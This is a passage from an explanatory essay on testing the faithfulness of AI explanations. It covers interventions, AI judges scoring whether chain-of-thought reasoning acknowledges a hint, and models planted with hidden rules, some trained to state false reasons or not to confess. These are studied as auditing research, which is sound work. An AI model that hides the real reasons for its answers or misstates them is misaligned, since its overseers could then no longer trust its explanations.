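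Researchers test claims about a model's internal parts in the same way. To see whether a part matters, they replace its activity and check whether the output changes. They can set the activity to zero, set it to its average over many inputs, or copy in its value from a run on another input.

Geiger and colleagues' small network, which returns the larger of two numbers, shows how much this choice can matter. It computes a − b, b − a and a + b, sets any negative result to zero, and halves the sum. Suppose the two differences, with negatives set to zero, each average 4 over the researcher's test inputs, and she runs the network on 7 and 3.

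| Change | a − b | b − a | a + b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| a − b set to zero | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| a − b set to its average | 4 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| b − a set to zero | 4 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| b − a set to its average | 4 | 4 | 10 | 9 |

She will conclude that a − b matters here and b − a doesn't if she uses zeros, and the reverse if she uses averages. Both calculations are correct. Using zeros tests whether it matters that a part has this value rather than zero, while using averages tests whether it matters that the part has this value rather than its usual one.

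Another problem with the last row is that both differences are positive, which can't happen for any pair of numbers. The network is therefore in a state that it never reaches by itself, the internal version of "Not a moment". A value copied from a real run is realistic on its own, but copying only one of the two values can still produce an impossible combination.

It helps to choose a replacement that suits the claim. If someone claims that a part of a language model holds the name of a city, the natural test is to replace that part's activity with its activity from a prompt about another city and see whether the answer changes to match. For a circuit, researchers can replace the activity inside it, which resembles testing comprehensiveness, or the activity everywhere outside it, which resembles testing sufficiency. However, quite different circuits may pass these tests.

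Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, block parts of a model's attention to test whether it answers from its reasoning or straight from the prompt. If the answer changes a lot when it can't draw on the prompt, the model was bypassing its reasoning. If the answer changes a lot when it can't draw on the reasoning, the reasoning was necessary. They also calculate gradients, which require no blocking and measure how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in the prompt or the reasoning.

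Jia and colleagues checked the scores on two models whose answers had changed because of a hint. Judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. The gradient scores ranked the models in the same order, while the score based on blocking the reasoning ranked them in the opposite order by a clear margin. Jia and colleagues treat the gradients as more reliable, but they compared only two models, and the ranking they were trying to match came from judges reading the text.

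Blocking attention from the answer to the prompt also leaves an indirect route between them. The model computed its activations over the reasoning text while attending to the prompt, and the answer can still draw on those activations. A hint in the prompt could therefore influence the answer even if the reasoning text never mentions it.

### Scorers that disagree

A person or, more often, another AI model has to decide whether a text mentions a hint. Zaman and Srivastava's AI judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These figures can all be true if mentions are rare. Suppose 16 of 100 texts mention the hint, and the judge reports 14 mentions, of which 5 are real. It has made 9 false reports and missed 11 mentions, so it is right about the other 80 texts. A judge that never reported a mention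 would be right about 84. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on texts with no hint words and reached the same conclusions.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 1 if two scorers always agree, and 0 if they agree only as often as they would if each gave their usual number of yeses and noes at random.

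Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three scorers on 10,276 cases from the 12 models in *Lie to Me*. In each case, a hint had changed the model's answer. The first scorer searched for set phrases, such as "the professor suggested", and found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of cases. The second also gave texts without such phrases to a panel of three language models, and found one in 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the hint served as a reason for the answer in 69.7%.

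The biggest disagreement concerned hints that appeal to a model's tendency to go along with other people's opinions. Young reports these verdicts for the second scorer and Claude:

| | Claude: acknowledged | Claude: not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases and panel: acknowledged | 1,095 | 883 |
| Phrases and panel: not acknowledged | 2 | 54 |

The phrases and panel agree with Claude on 1,149 of 2,034 cases, or 56.5%. The phrases and panel give a yes in 97.2% of cases and Claude in 53.9%. By chance, both would give a yes in 0.972 × 0.539 = 52.4% of cases and a no in 0.028 × 0.461 = 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 53.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06, barely better than chance. It was highest, at 0.42, for hints that show the model code that supposedly grades its answer.

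The kappa of 0.06 probably reflects Claude's stricter standard rather than guessing by either scorer, since all but two of the 1,097 texts that Claude accepted were also accepted by the other scorer. In a typical text, the model notes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and adds that it also arrives at B. This mentions the hint, but nobody can tell from the text alone whether the hint was a reason for the answer, because the analysis may be genuine or may have been steered towards B from the start.

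The choice of scorer also affects which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models when scored by the phrases and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh when scored by Claude, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young had no human labels to show which scorer was more accurate, and even good labels would show only what the text says. To check whether the text is true of the model, researchers need cases where they already know the model's reasons.

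A figure such as Anthropic's 39% for R1 therefore has a narrow meaning. In cases where particular hints changed the model's answers to particular questions, one scorer found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint 39% of the time. This doesn't mean that 39% of R1's everyday reasoning is faithful. The figure also isn't directly comparable with Young's figures for R1 (74.8% from Claude and 94.8% from the phrases and panel), because the prompts, the model version and the scoring all differed.

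The percentage also leaves out how often a model follows hints in the first place. Gema and colleagues therefore report a second rate:

unacknowledged influence = share of answers that follow the hint × (1 − share of those that acknowledge it)

Suppose one model follows 80% of hints and acknowledges 80% of those it follows, while another follows 10% and acknowledges 20% of those. The first has a much higher acknowledgement rate, but it follows a hint without acknowledging it in 16% of its answers, compared with 8% for the second.

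Comparisons within a single study are safer because the questions, hints and scorer stay the same. When Gema and colleagues had a second AI judge rescore every text, acknowledgement rates rose for all 15 models and some models changed rank. But with both judges, models acknowledged a preference less often when it came from a tool or when they had to infer it.

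## Checking faithfulness tests on models whose rule is known

According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, existing faithfulness tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary from one task or model to another. When two tests disagree about an explanation, researchers would have to compare each test's result with the model's true computation to find out which is right, but nobody knows that computation for an ordinary trained model.

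Research on circuits has the same problem. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that a procedure for checking circuits is valid only if it can tell true circuits from false ones, and that nobody knows the true circuits of the models they care about. Some researchers check against circuits that people have worked out by hand, but this takes a lot of work and the people may be wrong.

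The main alternative is to plant a rule by training or building a model so that the right explanation is known in advance. The invented lender's network works this way. We can tell that "Your income is too low" is false only because the example stipulates that the network counts inquiries.

### Is Rihanna a singer?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, make two versions of a language model that give the same answer for different reasons. They edit the first to treat Rihanna as a researcher and the second to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "No" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful only to the first version, although it fits both answers equally well.

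A good faithfulness test should notice the difference. Zaman and Srivastava define a test's diagnosticity as the share of such pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score:

diagnosticity = pairs where the faithful explanation scores higher / all pairs

One test replaces the explanation with dots and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. In an invented example, the "researcher" version gives "No" a probability of 0.70 after the dots, 0.96 after the researcher explanation and 0.93 after the lawyer explanation. The explanations score 0.26 and 0.23, so the test correctly ranks the researcher explanation higher. But if the lawyer explanation had raised the probability to 0.98, the test would have wrongly ranked it higher. That could easily happen, because both explanations contain the words "not a singer", which are a good reason to answer "No" whatever job the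 model associates with her.

Zaman and Srivastava checked seven tests on two models and four kinds of question. Ranking each pair at random would score 0.50. These are the results for five tests of reasoning text on two of the tasks:

| Test | Fact checks, Qwen | Fact checks, Gemma | Analogies, Qwen | Analogies, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.501 | 0.300 |
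| Replace it with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.554 | 0.551 |
| Insert mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.580 | 0.599 |
| Reword it | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.561 | 0.509 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.318 | 0.939 |

CC-SHAP compares how much each word of the question contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. Its scores include the highest in the table and one of the lowest. The test with dots did well on Qwen's fact checks and much worse than chance on Gemma's. Rewording was the most consistent test. It scored statistically significantly above 0.50 in five of eight measurements, but never above 0.61. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, no test was significantly better than chance.

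Two other tests, simulatability and one that inserts random words into the question, scored between 0 and 0.08. These scores are low partly because a tie counts as a failure, and the two explanations usually tie because each test can give an explanation only a few different scores. The low scores therefore mean that the tests rarely distinguished the explanations, not that they scored the false ones higher. The chance baseline for a yes/no test is 0.25 rather than 0.50, because a test that labelled each explanation "faithful" or "unfaithful" by tossing a coin would score 0.25.

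The answer key could also be wrong, since an edit may not work. Zaman and Srivastava therefore checked whether each edited model gave the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability than the other. It nearly always did on the fact checks, but less than half the time on the analogies, where the edit had to override well-known facts such as which city is a country's capital. This makes CC-SHAP's 0.939 hard to interpret. The fact checks are better evidence, and on them the same test could score very well on one model and poorly on the other.

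For the main experiment, Zaman and Srivastava generated explanations to match the edits, some of them with GPT-4o. When the edited models generated their own explanations, the tests generally scored lower, partly because those explanations often left out the edited fact.

### Hidden decision trees

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules on a larger scale to find out whether interpretability tools help when a model doesn't explain its decisions. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes/no decisions about whether to buy a car, whether to choose a film or whether a request to an AI system breaks policy. Each case has ten fields, such as a car's price and condition, and each copy learned its own randomly generated decision tree that uses one to four of them. For example, a rule might be to answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated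 risk is above 70.

The models also differed in the explanations they learned to give. One third learned to give the true reason after each decision, one third learned to give a false reason based on entirely different fields, and the rest learned only to make the decisions.

An AI auditor, GPT-5.1, saw ten of a model's decisions and wrote down the rule it thought the model was following. Another language model applied that rule to 90 new cases. In some runs the auditor also saw the model's stated reasons or the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten cases. The table gives the percentage of new decisions predicted correctly:

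| What the auditor saw | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| And the model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| And RelP scores | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| And plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| And logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| And sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| And a circuit trace | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

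The column headings refer to how the models were trained. Only the auditor in the second row read the explanations.

Gradients (the decision's sensitivity to small changes in the input) and RelP, a refined version of them, raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points when the model gave no explanation or a false one. The other tools gave no reliable benefit. (The logit lens reads a middle layer as if it were the last one and lists the words it would produce.)

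RelP was more helpful for finding the right fields than for predicting decisions. It raised the auditor's score for naming the fields in the rule from 61.6 out of 100 without explanations to 78.4. On rules with four fields, it raised accuracy in predicting decisions only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Such a rule has 15 branching points, each of which can have its own threshold, and ten examples aren't enough to work those out.

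Zhong and colleagues also looked at why the other tools failed. Whether a field was in the rule explained 56% of the variation in scores from RelP, 19% in those from plain gradients, and at most about 2% in those from the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder methods they analysed. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored. A sparse autoencoder may, for example, show an active feature for a car's condition because the text mentions the condition, whether or not the model uses it to decide.

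An AI agent, Claude Code, then spent about 25 hours trying to build a better auditor. After 78 attempts, it had gained another 1 or 2 points over RelP but found no new source of information.

### What the auditor could have learned by asking

In the models that explained themselves truthfully, RelP raised the auditor's score by 6.4 points over seeing ten decisions alone. Reading the model's own explanation raised it by 8.8 points, with no access to the model's internals. A researcher who made only the first comparison would call RelP a success. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder. A tool can seem to reveal something about a model that anyone could have found out by asking it. AuditBench, for instance, does not limit the number of questions or, apart from training the models not to confess, what they learned to say about their rules.

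Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Let D be the ten observed decisions, V the model's stated reasons, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, which always includes X:

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The left side holds because the best predictor can ignore the tool. On the right, I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If the model has truthfully stated its whole rule, the decision follows from that rule and the case, so I and the possible gain are both zero. If the tool reveals 0.02 nats (the natural unit of information), the gain can't exceed √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

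The limit applies to an ideal predictor, and GPT-5.1 isn't one. An ideal predictor's accuracy wouldn't fall when it read false explanations, but GPT-5.1's fell from 75.0% to 73.1%. GPT-5.1 also didn't use all the information in the ten decisions. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten decisions, and takes a majority vote. The program had no access to the model's internals, and it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. It did about as well as GPT-5.1 with plain gradients, and in the last condition almost as well as GPT-5.1 with RelP.

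The comparison isn't quite fair, because the program uses the fact that the rule is a decision tree, which GPT-5.1 isn't given. RelP also identified the fields better than the program did. Still, some of the 3 to 5 points may have come from making up for weak reasoning about the examples rather than from information found only in the internals.

### Circuits known by construction

In Pando, researchers chose the rule, but training determined how the model carried it out. To test explanations of circuits, researchers need to control the model's internal parts too. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Researchers then know exactly how the network carries out the program. But most of the network's weights and activations are zero, which is very unusual, so a method that works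 on it may not work on other networks.

Gupta and colleagues wanted known circuits in more realistic networks, so they trained new small transformers to imitate Tracr-compiled programs step by step. During training, they repeatedly swapped values from another input into matching parts of the network and the program (an interchange intervention), and penalised the network if the two outputs differed.

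An earlier version of this training did only that, and it could leave the wrong mechanism in place. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 in one part. That part does so, but two others compute x and −x, and the network adds all three. Because the extra terms cancel out, every answer is right and the network passes every swap in the intended part. But the other two parts still affect the output, since swapping only one of them changes the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which applies whenever swapping activity outside the intended circuit changes the output.

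Their collection has 86 of these models, and they used 16 to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see whether they matter, did clearly better than subnetwork probing, which learns what parts it can switch off. An earlier comparison had shown no significant difference between the two because it relied largely on circuits that people had found by hand, which are a less reliable reference.

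After finding a circuit, someone still has to explain what its parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark with 163 labelled parts from 84 of the InterpBench circuits. In one circuit, which computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x", one part detects each "x" and another takes the average. AI agents receive the circuit and some examples, form a hypothesis about each part, and test the hypothesis by intervening on that part.

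The best agents chose the right one of five general roles for 79% of the parts and correctly described the overall task for 83% of the circuits. Descriptions of what individual parts did were weaker, scoring 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models' hypotheses nearly always fitted what they had observed, but the models had trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but only 52% of its attempts to run code worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran code successfully 93% of the time, but its experiments were weaker.

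Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code without a fixed procedure. It described the overall task as accurately as their own agent did, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 4 cases it never loaded the model and worked out the task from the examples alone. A correct description of what a circuit achieves is therefore weak evidence that the explainer learned how the circuit works.

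### Dead salmon

A method that finds a planted circuit might also find circuits where there are none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The results of a standard analysis showed apparent brain activity related to the photographs, because the analysis tested so many locations that some looked significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for AI. Heatmaps can still look plausible after researchers randomise a network's weights, and sparse autoencoders find seemingly meaningful features in untrained transformers.

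The paper proposes running the same analysis on many random networks and counting how many do at least as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 4 of 100 random networks match the trained network's score, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. If none do, p is about 0.01.

In one experiment, the researchers trained probes to predict from the activations of the language model BERT whether a film review was positive. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for 100 random versions of BERT. Many researchers would have taken the comparison with guessing alone as evidence that BERT represents sentiment. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks.

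The other layers may still contain such information. Random layers scramble the input but don't destroy it, so a probe can still use whatever was already in the words. The researchers tested this by predicting the latitude and longitude of places from a small model called Pythia. The numbers that represent the place names at the input already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this only to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the last layers, and this difference shows what the model computed beyond the information it received.

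A control network with all its weights randomised shows whether a finding depends on training, while one with only a few layers randomised shows whether it depends on those layers. Neither control can show that an explanation is true, because a false explanation could still score better on the trained network than on every randomised one if it picked up something the network learned in training.

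### Whether planted rules are too easy

One objection is that a planted rule may look nothing like one that a model learned by itself. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* gives good evidence for this. One model had extra training on documents with false facts about baking cakes. Even on unrelated web text, its activations differed from the original model's in a way that pointed to words such as "culinary". When the researchers amplified this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cake-baking methods. The researchers suspect overfitting, because every training document was about the same subject.

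Zhong and colleagues reply that failure is informative. If a tool can't recover a rule with at most four clearly labelled inputs, it probably won't succeed in a real audit, where the relevant features may not have names. Gupta and colleagues make a similar argument for their circuits. But success on an easy case shows little about hard ones. In the CHIVE experiments, the kinds of tools that had uncovered planted behaviours didn't help with ordinary behaviour.

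The reply also depends on the planted case being easier for the tool in question, which isn't always true. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their models were unusually small, possibly because they had trained the models to match the programs perfectly. This may explain why some gradient-based methods did badly on those models, although gradients were the most useful signal in Pando. Pando may be unfair to sparse autoencoders, since it used ones made for the original Gemma model, which didn't contain the planted rules. Zhong and colleagues tried mixing ordinary text into the training, partly to keep the models closer to the original, but it didn't help these tools significantly.

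Khan and colleagues also tested their agents on a naturally trained model, using a ten-part circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had described the planted circuits best, narrowly ahead of Claude, but here it got only one part right and seven wrong. Claude got eight right and none wrong. Gemini often mistook activity that merely correlated with the answer for a cause of it. Ten parts are too few for a reliable ranking, and the researchers had to work out the correct roles by hand, which makes them less certain than the roles in planted circuits. Still, the result suggests that rankings on planted circuits may not hold for natural ones.

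### Whether anyone knows the mechanism

A planted rule also doesn't guarantee that researchers know how the model carries it out. Zhong and colleagues say their models may not contain decision trees. To find the correct fields for each model, they varied one field at a time and counted it if the decision changed in more than 1% of trials. This answer key describes behaviour, so Pando would not distinguish two models that follow the same rule by different steps, as the sorting and scanning programs do. Its main score, the accuracy of predictions about new cases, measures understanding. It can show that a tool identifies the right inputs, but not that the tool describes the computation correctly.

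The Rihanna experiment has a similar gap. In most runs, Zaman and Srivastava "edited" the model by adding the new fact to its prompt. If the model then answers "No", the fact may have changed the answer, but that doesn't prove the model reasoned from "researcher" to "not a singer". It might have become less likely to answer "Yes" to any question about Rihanna's career.

InterpBench comes closer to providing a known mechanism because its training constrains the models' parts as well as their outputs. But the evidence for its circuits comes from the same kind of intervention that researchers use to test circuits elsewhere, which may favour methods such as ACDC that also intervene. Gupta and colleagues found that only parts inside the circuit mattered when they replaced activity with its average, but that parts outside also mattered when they set activity to zero. They concede that the circuits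 may be "not entirely true", but add that many researchers consider setting activity to zero unreliable.

Only Tracr's models have a mechanism that people wrote, and Tracr's developers expect nobody will ever compile a full language model this way.

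## Different explanations that pass the same tests

Two explanations that contradict each other may both pass researchers' tests. For example, if the same applicants had low incomes and many inquiries, either income or inquiries could seem to explain the lender's refusals.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data, together with certain assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explanations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Under their definition, an explanation is identifiable if it meets a given standard of validity and no incompatible explanation does. Two explanations are incompatible if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

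### 45,543 readings of one small network

Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activity. The circuits had about 536 valid interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in total.

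They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms they tried matched perfectly, with a total of 159 different placements in the network.

A second XOR network shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. The activity of one of its neurons falls as more inputs are on:

| Inputs that are on | Neuron's activity | Reading with a cut-off near 0 | Reading with a cut-off of 0.32 |
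|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Above 0.32 | 1 | 1 |
| One | Between the cut-offs | 1 | 0 |
| Both | Below the lower cut-off | 0 | 0 |

With the lower cut-off, the neuron seems to detect "not both", and with the higher one it seems to detect "neither". A second neuron in the same layer follows the same pattern. XOR means "not both, and not neither", so a researcher can assign "not both" to the first neuron and "neither" to the second, or the other way round. Both versions fit perfectly and are among 24 valid interpretations of this circuit.

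The median number of interpretations rose with network size, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but using more than four gates did not clearly reduce it further. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

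### Rival circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2. The model had to finish a sentence with the right one of two names, as in the mango example that Sutter and colleagues used. Chen and colleagues searched for a circuit that could do this with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but both were right every time. (Two random sets of that size would share about 46.)

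Another result counts against treating the two circuits as independent routes to the same answer. Removing only the first circuit lowered accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing, even though all but 96 of the second circuit's connections remained. Either those 96 shared connections are crucial to both circuits, or the second circuit stops working when the other remaining connections are active.

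The circuits from 20 searches with the penalty had only 11 connections in common. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that there is no common core. However, 20 unrelated circuits of this size would almost certainly have no connection in common, and a core of 11 connections was enough for more than 90% accuracy. Three of them alone reached 86.7%. Removing any one of the three from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%. Chen and colleagues found circuits that worked without all three only when they searched separately for each order of the names in the sentence.

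Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied small groups of neurons. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, but the model first has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set their activity to what it was on the simpler question of who the main character is. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, here Simba, while doing the same with 12 random neurons never did.

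There are 4,096 ways to choose some, all or none of 12 neurons, and Yavuz tested every one.

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions where two groups with no neuron in common each did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. Separate groups were more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13 when it was more sure). This makes sense, because a small change can alter an uncertain answer. But Yavuz chose the dividing line between "less sure" and "more sure" after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs testing on new questions.

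### Whether the rival circuits do the same thing

Two studies disagree about whether different circuits for the same task carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, think the circuits they found do, while Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, thinks that different circuits work differently.

Bayat Makou and colleagues had five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the words were, and used ACDC to extract 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits for different word frequencies shared about 37% of their connections. But two circuits for the same frequency shared only about 38%, so most of the difference came from variation between runs.

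They then tested whether the differences mattered. Connections found for only one condition, such as rare words, helped with the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as with their own, though they might be expected to help mainly with their own. In the four larger models, replacing internal activity with activity from a prompt in another frequency band had the predicted effect at least 94% of the time. These tests can detect a real difference. When the researchers trained small models to copy under one cue and answer from memory under another, connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

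Mahale instead varied the analysis, using GPT-2 and the task with two names. The study combined different search methods, ways of removing connections, scoring rules and other settings that researchers already use. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour was located and how many parts it involved. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. When the study held circuit size fixed and left it out of the statement, they still differed 27.1% of the time.

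Mahale's evidence that the circuits work differently is a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, which means that they were right on the same prompts hardly more often than chance would predict. The comparison with Bayat Makou and colleagues is less straightforward than it looks:

| | Pythia circuits | GPT-2 circuits |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Word frequency and sample of prompts | Method and settings, prompts |
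| Accuracy | At least 80% of the full model's, in the four larger models | Average of 51% to 95%, depending on circuit size |
| Typical overlap | 37% to 59%, in the four larger models | 4% |
| Agreement on individual prompts | 78% to 93%, in the four larger models | 60% |
| Kappa | Near 0 for the same word frequency, 0.15 to 0.27 for different ones | 0.015 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time on the GPT-2 task, so some of Mahale's circuits can barely do it. A third of them have only 10 connections. Differences between circuits like these are weak evidence that the model has several working mechanisms.

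Kappa is also low for circuits that work. Suppose two circuits are each right on 90 of 100 prompts, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they will both be right on 81 prompts and both wrong on 1, so they agree on 82. This is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 0 shows that the circuits aren't identical, because identical circuits would make the same mistakes. But they could share the main steps and fail on different prompts because the search removed different minor parts. The Pythia results also suggest that kappa is a poor measure of mechanism, since it was lower between circuits extracted for the same word frequency than between circuits extracted for different frequencies.

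Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore have better evidence about mechanism, but only for circuits that a single method found on simple tasks. They also didn't distinguish between the positions in the prompt where a connection acted, which could hide some differences. Mahale's study is better evidence that two competent analysts can report different things about the same model. Running the Pythia tests on Mahale's most accurate circuits would help settle whether those circuits also share a mechanism.

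### The argument from multiple explanations

These results suggest a general argument against relying on such tests:

1. Several incompatible explanations pass the same test.
2. At most one of them is true.
3. So at least one false explanation passes, and passing doesn't show that an explanation is true.

Even if this is right, passing a test can still be evidence for an explanation. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR, and only four fitted the second network. If exactly one of the 56 were true and all were equally likely beforehand, passing the test would raise a formula's probability from 1 in 56 to 1 in 4.

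But more than one of these explanations may be true. Two of the four formulas, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are the same rule in different words. They match the same neurons, with the meaning of high and low activity reversed. The other two formulas only add a redundant check. Similarly, the neuron that seems to detect either "not both" or "neither" makes both distinctions. The two readings conflict only if they are meant as claims about which distinction the next layer uses.

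Several explanations can also be true because a model has redundant parts. If two separate groups of neurons can each change the answer from Scar to Simba, it is correct to say that each group is enough to change the answer, but wrong to say that the answer depends on either group alone. Chen and colleagues think GPT-2's rival circuits are all active in normal use, unlike backup parts that take over only after damage. However, accuracy dropped when they removed the first circuit, which is evidence against the circuits being fully independent routes to the answer.

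Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons for finding different circuits. The model may really contain redundant circuits, the search may be unstable, or many subsets of the same connections may work equally well. They have direct evidence of unstable searches and equally good subsets, but say that only disabling several circuits in a targeted way could establish redundancy.

In Mahale's study, the two most common statements were that GPT-2's behaviour is located in "early layers" (41.1%) and in "late layers" (28.5%). Mahale calls these contradictory. But the three connections that Chen and colleagues found run from the input through the first layer to the second-to-last one, so searches of a single mechanism might lead to either statement, depending on which parts they keep.

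The argument therefore challenges the claim "This is the mechanism" but not the weaker claim "This part is sufficient". Researchers often write as if they had shown the stronger claim. For example, Méloux and colleagues list papers that refer to "the circuit" for a task.

### Possible replies

One reply is to use stricter tests. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the circuit's own connections when testing it. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of any part in the circuit, and in the largest Pythia model this looser method raised the accuracy of one set of connections by 85 percentage points. Yavuz recommends replacing neurons' activity with their activity on other questions. In an experiment on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero weakened the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing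 the 12 neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, so there was no sign that they held information about a particular city.

Stricter tests remove some bad explanations, but they may still leave several. The XOR algorithms passed every interchange intervention. Preferring the simplest explanation also left more than one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise valid account. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, as the full theory of causal abstraction does.

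Researchers could instead report all the explanations that pass the tests. Mahale proposes this for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A company would list the defensible settings, publish the program that turns circuits into statements, and report what share of the settings give the most common statement. This report would expose an analyst who had picked a convenient result. Mahale's loosest standard requires 80% agreement between settings, and the GPT-2 statements reached 41%. But most settings can give the same false statement, and high agreement is easier to reach when statements are vague. The vaguest statement Mahale tested had only two possible versions and reached 73%.

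*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate that depends on the sample of inputs and the method, and notes that researchers seldom report how uncertain that estimate is. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests measuring how much of a model's behaviour a circuit accounts for, and correcting for the number of components tested. Both would help, but error bars for the choice of prompts would miss most of the problem. In Mahale's study, fixing the random seed, which selected the prompts, reduced disagreement by less than 0.1 percentage points. XOR has only four possible inputs, so more data can't reduce the number of circuits that compute it perfectly.

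The last option is to accept any explanation that is good enough for its purpose. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where two formulations describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Any of the 85 circuits is good enough to predict the XOR network's output, but deleting one may not remove the network's ability to compute XOR, because another could survive.

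## Whether passing one test shows passing another

In the XOR network, a circuit's success at predicting outputs was poor evidence about what would happen if a developer deleted the circuit. We can similarly ask how far passing any one of the three tests is evidence of passing another.

### The eight combinations

An explanation can pass or fail each of the three tests, which gives eight combinations. Few experiments have run all three tests on the same explanation, so most of the cases below are invented. The bail model is real and comes from the paper *How do I fool you?*

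| Faithful | Understood | Intended effect | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An applicant learns that the network refuses anyone with more than three inquiries in six months, waits, and gets the loan |
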